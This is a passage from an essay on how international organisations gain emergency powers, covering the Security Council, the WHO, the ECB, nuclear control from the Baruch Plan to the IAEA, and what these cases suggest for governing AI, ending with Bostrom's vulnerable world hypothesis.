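The contrast between the laws and the blacklists is Kreuder-Sonnen's best evidence. Both powers grew out of the same crisis, and the United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both, so their influence can't explain why the Council kept one and restricted the other. In E-International Relations, he points out that the main dispute about lawmaking came in 2004, when fear of terrorism was still high, and concerned only the rights of states. The dispute about the blacklists was most intense from 2006 to 2012, when the fear had receded, and concerned individuals who had lost basic rights.

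But the opponents of the blacklists also had a practical advantage. Sanctions on a person's money work only if governments and banks apply them, and European courts could stop this in a large part of the world economy. No court threatened Resolution 1373 in the same way. We can't tell from this case whether the Council gave way because its critics had the better argument or because the sanctions would otherwise have stopped working in Europe.

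### The WHO, SARS and swine flu

Before 2003, the WHO had very little power over epidemics. The International Health Regulations of 1969, the binding rules on diseases that cross borders, allowed it to publicise an outbreak only if the affected country approved.

SARS, a new form of pneumonia, appeared in November 2002 and spread to 32 countries and territories, infecting 8,096 people and killing 774. In April 2003 the WHO, under Gro Harlem Brundtland, advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and the Chinese province of Guangdong, without asking the authorities there. It later extended the warnings to ten areas, including parts of Canada, and publicly rebuked China for withholding information, although China had a legal right to do so. The advice was not binding, but it cost Hong Kong and Toronto a great deal of business.

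Person-to-person spread of SARS ended within months, and most governments considered the WHO's response a success. Its officials had been trying to revise the regulations for years with little progress, and they could now point to SARS as proof that they needed more power. In 2005 the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, adopted new regulations. They allow the WHO's director-general, after consulting a committee of experts, to declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and recommend what states should do.

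Under Mark Tushnet's test for emergency laws, SARS was an opportunity as well as a justification, since the proposal existed before the crisis. The epidemic was also a good reason for the change, because a country that hides an epidemic endangers all the others.

The WHO used its new powers against swine flu in 2009, declaring an emergency in April and a pandemic in June. The pandemic declaration triggered contracts that committed governments to buying vaccines and drugs from pharmaceutical companies. Swine flu turned out to be relatively mild. According to Vabulas (2020), in *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, critics attacked the WHO for secrecy and for being too close to the industry, and it accepted new procedures and rules on conflicts of interest.

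This fits the theory, since the WHO could hardly persuade people that its measures had been necessary once they had seen how mild the disease was. However, the WHO kept the power to declare emergencies and used it again for Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2016. Kreuder-Sonnen's article lists swine flu as an example of the WHO using the powers it gained after SARS, while his book treats the aftermath as a rollback. Both descriptions are accurate, because a "rollback" in his theory can be quite modest, and here governments restricted the WHO's use of the power but did not take it away.

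The Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people, also showed that an organisation can have a power and still be slow to use it. The WHO declared an emergency only in August 2014, about five months after Guinea had confirmed the outbreak.

### The European Central Bank and the Troika

The EU's treaties forbid the European Central Bank to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them. In 2010, when several euro countries were close to being unable to borrow, the bank began buying their bonds from investors. In 2012 its president, Mario Draghi, said it would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The bank then announced Outright Monetary Transactions, a programme of potentially unlimited purchases for countries that accepted economic reforms. It never had to buy any bonds under this programme, because the announcement helped bring borrowing costs down. The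 EU's Court of Justice upheld the programme in 2015, largely deferring to the bank's expertise.

The ECB also joined the European Commission and the International Monetary Fund in a group known as the Troika. Euro governments lent money to Greece, Ireland and Portugal on strict conditions, which the Troika negotiated and checked that the countries met. It demanded cuts to public services and changes to labour law, including lower minimum wages. From 2015 it could also review Greek economic bills and in effect veto them, because Greece needed the next loan payment.

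The Troika came closest of these cases to having enforcement power. It had no troops and no inspectors with a right of entry, but a government near bankruptcy couldn't afford to refuse it. This would work much less well on a rich country that doesn't need to borrow.

Elected governments supported these expansions of power, so it would be misleading to say that officials seized it from them. Kreuder-Sonnen himself says that Germany and the other creditor countries led the effort to empower the Troika. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, writing in Heupel and colleagues, adds that creditor governments followed their voters fairly closely. In an early 2012 survey, Germans opposed bailout payments by 61 to 28 per cent. Both debtor and creditor governments supported the ECB's 2012 programme, which let the creditors shift some of the blame for helping debtors onto the bank. Greek voters had much less influence.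 They rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum in July 2015, but their government accepted similar terms days later.

In his article, Kreuder-Sonnen thought the whole arrangement was becoming permanent, and noted that the Troika still had its veto in Greece. But Greece left its last loan programme in August 2018. During the Covid-19 pandemic, EU governments borrowed jointly and gave out much of the money as grants, without a Troika. The rescue fund from 2012 remained, but no euro country took its pandemic loans.

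The European Central Bank expanded its bond buying in March 2020, when it announced purchases of €750 billion, which it later raised to €1,850 billion. In 2022 it created another scheme to buy the bonds of countries whose borrowing costs rise without good reason. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in May 2020 that the bank had not shown an earlier programme to be proportionate. The bank supplied its reasoning, and the programme continued.

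The proportionality theory explains this case better than the general tendency described in the article. Bond buying had visible results and harmed few identifiable people, while the Troika's demands were intrusive and economists still dispute whether they helped. Another, simpler explanation for the Troika's decline is that the countries concerned could borrow from investors again and no longer needed it.

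### Who gained from the leaps

| Leap | Who gained most | Who bore the cost | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council laws (2001) | The United States, which drafted Resolution 1373 from its own laws, and the other permanent members | States that had to change their laws, and opposition groups in some of them | The power, used on three subjects |
| Terrorism blacklists (2001) | Governments that wanted suspects listed | The people listed | The list, with independent review |
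| SARS measures (2003) | The WHO, and countries that avoided an epidemic | China and Canada | Emergency powers in the 2005 regulations |
| Swine flu measures (2009) | Vaccine and drug makers | Governments that bought more than they needed | The same powers, under tighter procedures |
| ECB bond buying (2010) | The ECB, indebted governments and their bondholders | Taxpayers, who shared the financial risk | The practice, on a much larger scale |
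| Troika conditions (2010) | Creditor governments | Workers and users of public services in debtor countries | A rescue fund, though not the Troika's programmes |

Powerful states gained in most of these cases and lost little in the others. China is a partial exception, because the WHO issued a travel warning against its wishes in 2003, but that is a mild measure. Kreuder-Sonnen notes that Resolution 1373 had its worst effects in smaller developing countries, whose governments used the new laws to suppress domestic opponents.

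Six cases are also very few for a theory with three conditions. By the time the Council reformed the blacklists, the fear of terrorism had faded, but the measures were unusually intrusive. Swine flu was mild, and governments had wasted money on it. It is therefore hard to tell which condition mattered. The reasoning may also be circular, because a researcher who knows which side won can easily conclude that its arguments were more credible.

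Vabulas questions the idea of a ratchet. If members keep a power after the emergency, they may have found that the old rules were inadequate, which would make it a reform. This describes the 2005 health regulations well, since all WHO members had a chance to debate them, but it describes Resolution 1373 poorly. She also suggests that the theory may amount to the claim that small changes last and large ones don't, and wonders how much rhetoric matters if powerful states have to consent anyway.

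Her most important point for the prospects of a world authority concerns crises in which international organisations (IOs) gained no power. Kreuder-Sonnen studied leaps in authority that took place, and he admits he can't say when they occur. She quotes his book's conclusion that the problem is "not the excess but a growing lack of IO authority".

### The WHO after Covid-19

Covid-19 was a far greater disaster than SARS. The WHO estimates that it caused almost 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in its first two years. If a severe crisis were enough to give an international organisation much greater authority, Covid-19 should have done so.

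The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020 and advised against restrictions on travel and trade, but most governments soon closed their borders anyway. Kreuder-Sonnen and Jonathan White acknowledge in Heupel and colleagues that the first months of the pandemic undermined international organisations, as the European migration crisis had done. Governments used their own emergency powers and saw little reason to grant any to the WHO. Kreuder-Sonnen's theory concerns what happens after a leap in an international organisation's power, so the pandemic doesn't contradict it. But the theory offers little help in predicting whether the next crisis would produce such a leap.

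Governments then tried to strengthen the rules by ordinary negotiation. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations so that the WHO can declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert than it could declare before. Negotiators dropped a proposal that states commit to following the WHO's recommendations in an emergency. The amendments also set up a States Parties Committee, which helps states carry out the regulations but can't punish them. A resolution reproduced by "The World and Japan" Database (2025) mentions the committee as a partner for later work on funding.

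The larger project was a new treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025). IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy, Poland and the Netherlands among the countries that abstained.

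The negotiators of the WHO Pandemic Agreement wrote explicit limits on the WHO's power into the text. Connected to India's *WHO member states adopt historic Pandemic Agreement to strengthen global health security* (2025) quotes a clause that denies the WHO's Secretariat, including the director-general, any authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies. Under the agreement, the WHO also cannot order lockdowns or compulsory vaccination.

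The old regulations had no such clause when Brundtland issued her warnings in 2003, probably because few people imagined that the WHO would issue them. Once states have seen an organisation expand its power, they may guard against further expansion, making it harder the second time, contrary to what one would expect from a ratchet.

The agreement's most demanding provision would require participating manufacturers to give the WHO access to 20 per cent of the relevant vaccines, tests and treatments they produce in a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. But governments left the details to an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and they haven't agreed on the annex.

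Developing countries fear they would hand over samples and genetic data without any guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines. The Hindustan Times article *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that rich countries want anonymous access to genetic sequences, which would make it very hard to tell which company owes what to whom.

Almost seven years after the virus appeared, the agreement binds no country. Countries can't sign it until they have adopted the annex, and sixty would then have to ratify it before it came into force. Countries missed the first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and gave themselves another year, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic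 Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target, and Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more sessions between January and March.

The United States, which had been the WHO's largest funder, has gone further and left. Its withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, and it also rejected the 2024 amendments, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) in Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty. The United States had benefited in 2003 when the WHO acted boldly to China's detriment, but now it refused even a modest, negotiated increase in the WHO's role.

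This supports Kreuder-Sonnen's view that a leap needs the consent of the most powerful states. The implications for his claims about proportionality are less clear. The pandemic was severe and the WHO's own measures were not intrusive, so by his account the case for giving it more power should have been persuasive. Many people may have seen the WHO as intrusive because they associated it with lockdowns, even though national governments had imposed them. But a theory that can explain either result by appealing to perceptions is difficult to test.

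### The UN's Emergency Platform

The UN also sought a general emergency role in advance of any crisis. In 2021 its secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an "Emergency Platform" for crises that affect many countries and many parts of life at once. In a policy brief of March 2023, he asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene it automatically after a large enough shock. His examples included pandemics, climate disasters, major cyberattacks and unforeseen events, so a disaster caused by AI would have qualified.

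The platform would have brought together governments, UN agencies, companies and others, and asked them for commitments to act. Critics called it a power grab, although it would have been temporary and could not have given orders to states. Their most reasonable objection was that the secretary-general would decide what counted as a shock, and so would both declare the emergency and lead the response. Clinton Rossiter had warned against combining these roles in national governments.

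Member states removed the platform from the Pact for the Future, a broad statement of aims they adopted in September 2024. The Pact only asks the secretary-general to consider ways to improve the UN's response to "complex global shocks", in consultation with members and within existing powers. It adds that an armed conflict does not by itself count as such a shock.

The theory of proportionality doesn't strictly apply to the platform, because nobody had used the power yet. In 2001, the Security Council gained a far greater power within seventeen days of the attacks, with the United States behind it. Guterres spent three years asking for the platform, with no new crisis to make it urgent and no great power pressing for it. States had time to consider how someone might misuse it, and they refused.

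The refusal made less practical difference than it might seem. In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted supplies of grain and fuel, Guterres set up a crisis group on food, energy and finance without needing special authority. A future secretary-general could do the same after a technological disaster, though governments and companies would be free not to take part.

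## What happened when the atomic bomb raised the same question?

Within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, the United States proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Under the plan, no great power could have vetoed the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The Soviet Union rejected it. Governments later accepted a much weaker system, in which inspectors check most countries to make sure they don't build nuclear weapons, while five countries keep theirs.

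The atomic bomb brought countries closer to creating a world authority than any other dangerous technology has. The bombing of Hiroshima had made the danger plain, and the only country that had the weapon officially proposed such an authority.

### One world or none

Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were among the many people who concluded that only a world government could prevent nuclear war. They expected other countries to learn to make the bomb within years, and nobody knew of a defence against it. Independent states had always gone to war sooner or later, so the next great war would destroy the cities of both sides unless a higher authority took charge of their weapons. *One World or None*, a book of essays that American atomic scientists published in March 1946, gave the movement its slogan.

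In the *Atlantic Monthly* of November 1945, Einstein proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain form a world government and hand over their military strength to it. It would have the right to intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority. He admitted he feared the tyranny of such a government, but he feared another war more. He wanted the Soviet Union to write the first draft of the constitution so that it would be less distrustful. Four leading Soviet scientists replied in 1947 that a world government would be a cover for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies.

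Russell wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). One listener remembered a speech in which he went further and called for a nuclear attack before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Russell later led Britain's campaign for nuclear disarmament, but he conceded in a 1959 interview that such a threat made sense only if one was prepared to carry it out.

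These ideas had wide support for a few years. In a Gallup poll of August 1946, 54 per cent of Americans wanted the UN to become a world government with control over all armed forces, including their own. In 1949 over a hundred members of the House of Representatives sponsored a resolution in favour of world federation. The resolution never passed, and the movement lost most of its momentum when the Korean War began in 1950.

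Mark Tushnet's test for emergency laws, whether the proposal existed before the crisis, gives a mixed result here. Emery Reves had published *The Anatomy of Peace*, which argued for world government, two months before Hiroshima, and the bomb turned it into a best-seller. But the bomb gave Robert Hutchins, who ran the University of Chicago, a new reason to support the idea. He said he had had little hope for a world state until the bomb fell.

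The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr made one of the best objections to world government in "The Illusion of World Government" (1949). He thought a government can't create the community it needs in order to be obeyed. A common enemy had often united peoples, but he knew of none who had united out of fear of each other.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

American officials took up a narrower idea, a world monopoly over one technology. In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee led by his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy. The committee turned to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large federal power agency. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, had the most influence on the result.

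The consultants began by trying to design a system of inspection, but within two months they agreed unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explained in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that making fuel for power stations involves much the same steps as making explosives for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at a government's intentions. Inspectors would also fall behind the science, and could not search intelligently for a factory whose working principle they did not know. One uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that talented people would want this job, and expected Americans to resent the intrusion as much as anyone else.

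They proposed putting the dangerous work under international control. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, mine them, and run all the plants that could make bomb material. It alone would do research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could still run small research reactors, and later certain power stations, with a licence and fuel leased from the Authority.

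This arrangement would make cheating much easier to spot. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* points out that any uranium mine outside the Authority's control would be illegal, whatever its owner meant to do with the ore. Inspectors would no longer have to prove a motive. The argument depended on the physical fact that no one could make a bomb without uranium.

The consultants said nothing about punishment because, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they didn't want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. They relied instead on early warning and geography. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, other governments would also have plants within reach, and time to respond. National governments would still have had to supply the force needed to stop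 an offender.

The consultants also relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel, a technique that didn't work. They hoped that mixing in another isotope would let the fuel run a reactor but not explode. They admitted that a skilled team might reverse the process, and other scientists soon attacked the idea as impractical. Without denaturing, many of the reactors the consultants meant to leave to governments would also have been dangerous.

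Under the plan, the United States would give up its secrets in four steps. It would first tell other governments enough to judge the plan, and that information might cut the time a capable country needed to build a bomb from five years to four. Once the Authority existed, the United States would give it most of the remaining science. It would share the industrial know-how when the Authority was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb last. Acheson's committee set no date for the United States to stop making bombs, leaving that decision to the American government in light of world events.

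### The Baruch Plan

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work, and his biggest change to the plan concerned punishment. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he said the world's peoples wanted "an international law with teeth in it".

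Baruch listed five offences, among them possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and wilfully interfering with its work. The treaty would fix severe penalties for them in advance. He suggested that individuals could also be punished under the principles of the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders, then under way. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. He argued there would be no time for debate, because a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within a year.

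As Zaidi and Dafoe note, Baruch also left more of the mining and refining to private companies and wanted a survey of uranium supplies as one of the first steps. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working and the punishments were in place.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed this order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss how to check compliance.

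| Issue | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | The Authority owns or leases the deposits and does the mining | The Authority controls supplies, with a larger role for private firms | No international control |
| Plants that make bomb material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns what they produce | No international ownership |
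| Inspection | Mostly a by-product of the Authority's own work | Much the same, with guaranteed access for its staff | To be settled after the ban |
| Punishment | Not specified | Penalties fixed in advance, with no veto | Each country's own courts, and the veto remains |
| American bombs | No date for ending production | Given up after the controls work | Destroyed within three months |

The authority Baruch proposed would have been unprecedented then, and still would be today. It would have had staff with a right of entry in every country, a monopoly over an industry, and penalties that applied even to the permanent members of the Security Council.

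### The Soviet objections and the vote

The Soviet government's most concrete complaint was about the order of events. *Pravda* asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition. Some Americans agreed. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, told Truman that the Soviet Union had only two cards in the negotiation: American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. He said Baruch's plan would make it show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game.

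Soviet officials also expected the United States to dominate the Authority, since most UN members were then more aligned with Washington than with Moscow. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought any such body would in reality be American. Its inspectors would learn where the Soviet nuclear sites were, and American bombers could use that information to target them. The fear had some basis, because several American generals and columnists were calling for a preventive war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States order Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

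Much of the public quarrel was about the veto, which probably mattered less than either side claimed. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a UN vote would neither force them to nor stop them. Removing the veto would have made more difference to a small country protected by a great power.

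The Soviet position did move a little. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946. The inspection would have come under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Skobeltsyn had warned a month earlier that the Soviet Union looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification, so the change may have been mainly for show.

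At the end of December 1946, the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so its abstention was enough to defeat the plan. Talks continued without result, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb.

### A sincere offer, or one built to be refused?

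People disagree about whether the Baruch Plan was sincere. The foreword to *The Baruch Plan*, a 1970s House Foreign Affairs Committee study, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control. The historian Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, discusses the view that Baruch designed it as a propaganda ploy.

The evidence of sincerity varies from person to person. Lilienthal's consultants seem to have been entirely sincere, since they worked full time on the problem and changed their minds as they learned more. Baruch's sincerity is more doubtful, since historians largely conclude that he preferred no deal, which would leave the United States ahead for years, to one that involved real concessions. Truman was interested at first but had lost hope by the middle of 1946, and from then on his administration negotiated mainly to put the blame for failure on the Soviet Union.

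The danger was real, and the powers Baruch asked for were a serious answer to it, so his plan wasn't a pretext for seizing power. But he may have expected a refusal, and a government can support a world authority because it's confident that the authority will never exist.

A more generous offer would probably have failed too. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Gromyko said forty years later that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". He added that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his either.

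*Cold War to Code War*, an essay by ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, blames the failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty and describes what they lose in arms control as largely symbolic. That doesn't fit the events of 1946, when the Soviet Union stood to lose the secrecy of its nuclear sites and its chance of catching up, and the United States the weapon it was counting on to offset the Soviet army in Europe.

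### What came instead

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower revived the idea of an international atomic body in a milder form. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in Vienna in 1957, has to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about lessons for AI, rightly calls it much weaker than the body Baruch had proposed. The IAEA doesn't own the world's uranium or run its reactors, and it inspects only where a state has agreed to inspections. If a state breaks the rules, the IAEA can withdraw its help, suspend the state's membership rights and report it to the Security Council.

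The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, greatly extended the reach of these inspections, but it gives its members unequal duties. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a bomb before 1967, could keep their weapons and promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. All other members had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology. Almost every country has joined. India never has, and it has long objected to the double standard.

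A country can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. In 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two North Korean sites that it suspected held evidence of undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would withdraw from the treaty. It suspended that decision, then left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Years of Security Council sanctions haven't made it disarm.

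The system has still done better than many people expected. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and more than sixty years later only nine do. The treaty is only partly responsible, because American and Soviet guarantees also gave many allies less reason to build their own weapons. But although the more powerful authority was never created, the modest one that most countries accepted has probably prevented some bombs from being built.

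### Chernobyl and Iraq

Chernobyl is a better guide to what governments do after an accident. A reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing until Swedish instruments picked up the fallout two days later. On 26 September, governments adopted two conventions at the IAEA. One requires a country to notify others quickly of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The other sets out how countries can ask for help and offer it.

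Governments concluded both treaties unusually quickly, and the first came into force within another month. The Soviet Union supported them, although its own secrecy had made them necessary. But neither treaty gives anyone the power to enter a country, close a reactor or punish a government that stays silent. A state that receives a request for help can decline, and the country where the accident happened normally directs the work on its own territory. The five nuclear powers also kept nuclear weapons accidents out of the duty to notify, though they said they would report them voluntarily.

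The next major accident, the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, didn't lead to enforcement either. Switzerland proposed a binding rule that countries upgrade their older reactors, but the United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 governments settled for a nonbinding declaration.

Iraq was treated very differently after it lost the Gulf War of 1991. The Security Council made the ceasefire depend on Iraq giving up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and its nuclear weapons programme. It created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy the weapons, and gave the nuclear work to the IAEA. The inspectors could go anywhere without delay, seize documents, and fly helicopters and spy planes over the country. In September 1991 Iraqi soldiers trapped one team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it had found papers about the nuclear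 programme. The team refused to give up the papers and eventually left with them.

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors had regularly visited its main nuclear centre while secret work went on in nearby buildings. Lilienthal's consultants had foreseen this weakness in 1946. Under the treaty, inspectors mostly checked what Iraq had declared, but after the war they could search for undeclared work.

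The inspectors destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions, filled and unfilled, and dozens of missiles. American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had no remaining stockpiles, so the combination of inspection, sanctions and the threat of force had largely worked. But that success depended partly on a trade embargo that did great harm to Iraqi civilians. UNSCOM also lost much of its claim to be impartial when it emerged that American intelligence had used its operations to spy on the Iraqi government. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq didn't let the Security Council's weapons inspections resume until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. Inspectors from the IAEA and the UN body that had replaced UNSCOM then worked in Iraq until just before the invasion in March 2003.

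Governments have been much more willing to approve coercion against other countries than against themselves. All five permanent members of the Security Council voted for the resolution that created UNSCOM, but none has accepted anything similar for itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also places the lightest duties on the countries with the most dangerous weapons.

Great powers have accepted intrusive inspection of their own territory when it was mutual. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit missile bases at short notice, and each stationed inspectors permanently outside a factory in the other country. But neither had to obey a higher authority, and either could leave the treaty, as the United States did in 2019.

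### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude for AI

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the years from 1943 to 1951 for lessons on governing a powerful new technology such as AI. They are surprised that international control got as far as it did. They think a government may seriously consider a plan that would normally look naive if the technology is spectacular enough and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. Both were true in 1946, just after the worst war in history.

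They also think that such plans need the support of officials who care mainly about their own country's power. This support can be decisive, as Truman's was, but it is easy to lose. After news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, American enthusiasm fell sharply. By 1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

Secrecy made good decisions harder to make. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, and few people had the information to contradict him. The Soviet Union built one in four years. Officials who expected a long monopoly saw little reason to trade it away.

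Zaidi and Dafoe see a deeper obstacle in the conflict between openness and security. The Soviet Union could not accept inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States, because they would have exposed it to attack, and weaker inspections would have reassured nobody. They doubt that better diplomacy could have solved this problem. A solution would have required something like Stalin's early death, or two sides of equal strength.

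Zaidi and Dafoe are careful about how much this proves, since it is one case and most of the surviving evidence is American. Signore Galilei concludes more boldly that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly on a dangerous technology. The later history of the IAEA supports that conclusion, although limited enforcement failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

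AI differs from atomic energy in several ways, and most of the differences would make control harder. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies develop most AI. Businesses around the world already use AI and would lose money if an authority restricted it, while in 1946 hardly anyone made a living from atomic energy. People had seen photographs of Hiroshima, but the worst dangers of AI may remain theoretical until it is too late to prevent them. The consultants also had one material to control, uranium. Advanced computer chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but they have many harmless uses, and people can copy a finished program in a way they can't copy a bomb.

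Some differences are more encouraging. The great powers know far more about each other than they did in 1946, and Zaidi and Dafoe, writing in 2021, thought the powers' interests were less directly opposed. But they also pointed out that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it has enough to survive an attack and strike back, whereas they saw no obvious point at which more powerful AI would stop being an advantage. A government may therefore never feel it has enough to stop.

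## What powers would the proposed international bodies for AI have?

The proposed international bodies for AI range from a shared laboratory with no power over anyone to a coalition that would inspect data centres worldwide and forbid the training of more capable systems. Most would have much less power than a world government. Even the strictest would control only one technology and leave armies, taxes and ordinary law to states.

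The stricter proposals share the idea that some technologies are too dangerous for a world of independent states, though the best-known argument for that idea isn't mainly about AI.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care.

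His main example is the atomic bomb. It takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew this until physicists had done the work. If sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had released the same energy, anyone could have destroyed a city, and among billions of people, some would have.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly all serious crimes, and there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation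 even if they suffered greatly themselves. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world GDP for over a decade.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four ways a technology could make the world vulnerable.

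| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Home-made nuclear weapons | Very effective policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors, usually states, have strong reasons to do something devastating | An arms race in which whoever strikes first is safe | Global governance |
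| 2b | Very many people gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance that makes every state do its part |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people go ahead in good faith | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone who could run the experiment shares it |

Bostrom then considers how to make such a world safe. Stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe, although he favours slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives wouldn't help much against the first type, since one malicious person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. That leaves preventive policing and global governance, which together would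 protect against most of these dangers.

In the "High-tech Panopticon" that Bostrom describes, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would flag suspicious activity, and officers would review the flagged recordings. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, no country could safely opt out. Bostrom compares a state that refused, even to uphold privacy protections in its constitution, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

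Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its beliefs on everyone. He adds that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good, because no other country would be left to try something better. He claims that his hypothesis is a reason in favour of such powers, and a stronger reason the more likely the hypothesis is to be true, but he doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

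Bostrom's argument supports a narrower set of powers than the Panopticon might suggest. It justifies only the power to stop acts that almost everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could end in devastation. But Bostrom admits that one dominant superpower could meet these needs by imposing its will on everyone else. His hypothesis alone therefore can't show that an international authority should hold this power, or that it would be legitimate.

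The case for universal surveillance also depends on not knowing what the next dangerous invention will be. When people know the source of a danger, they can often address it with lesser powers. For biological weapons, Bostrom himself suggests vetting laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

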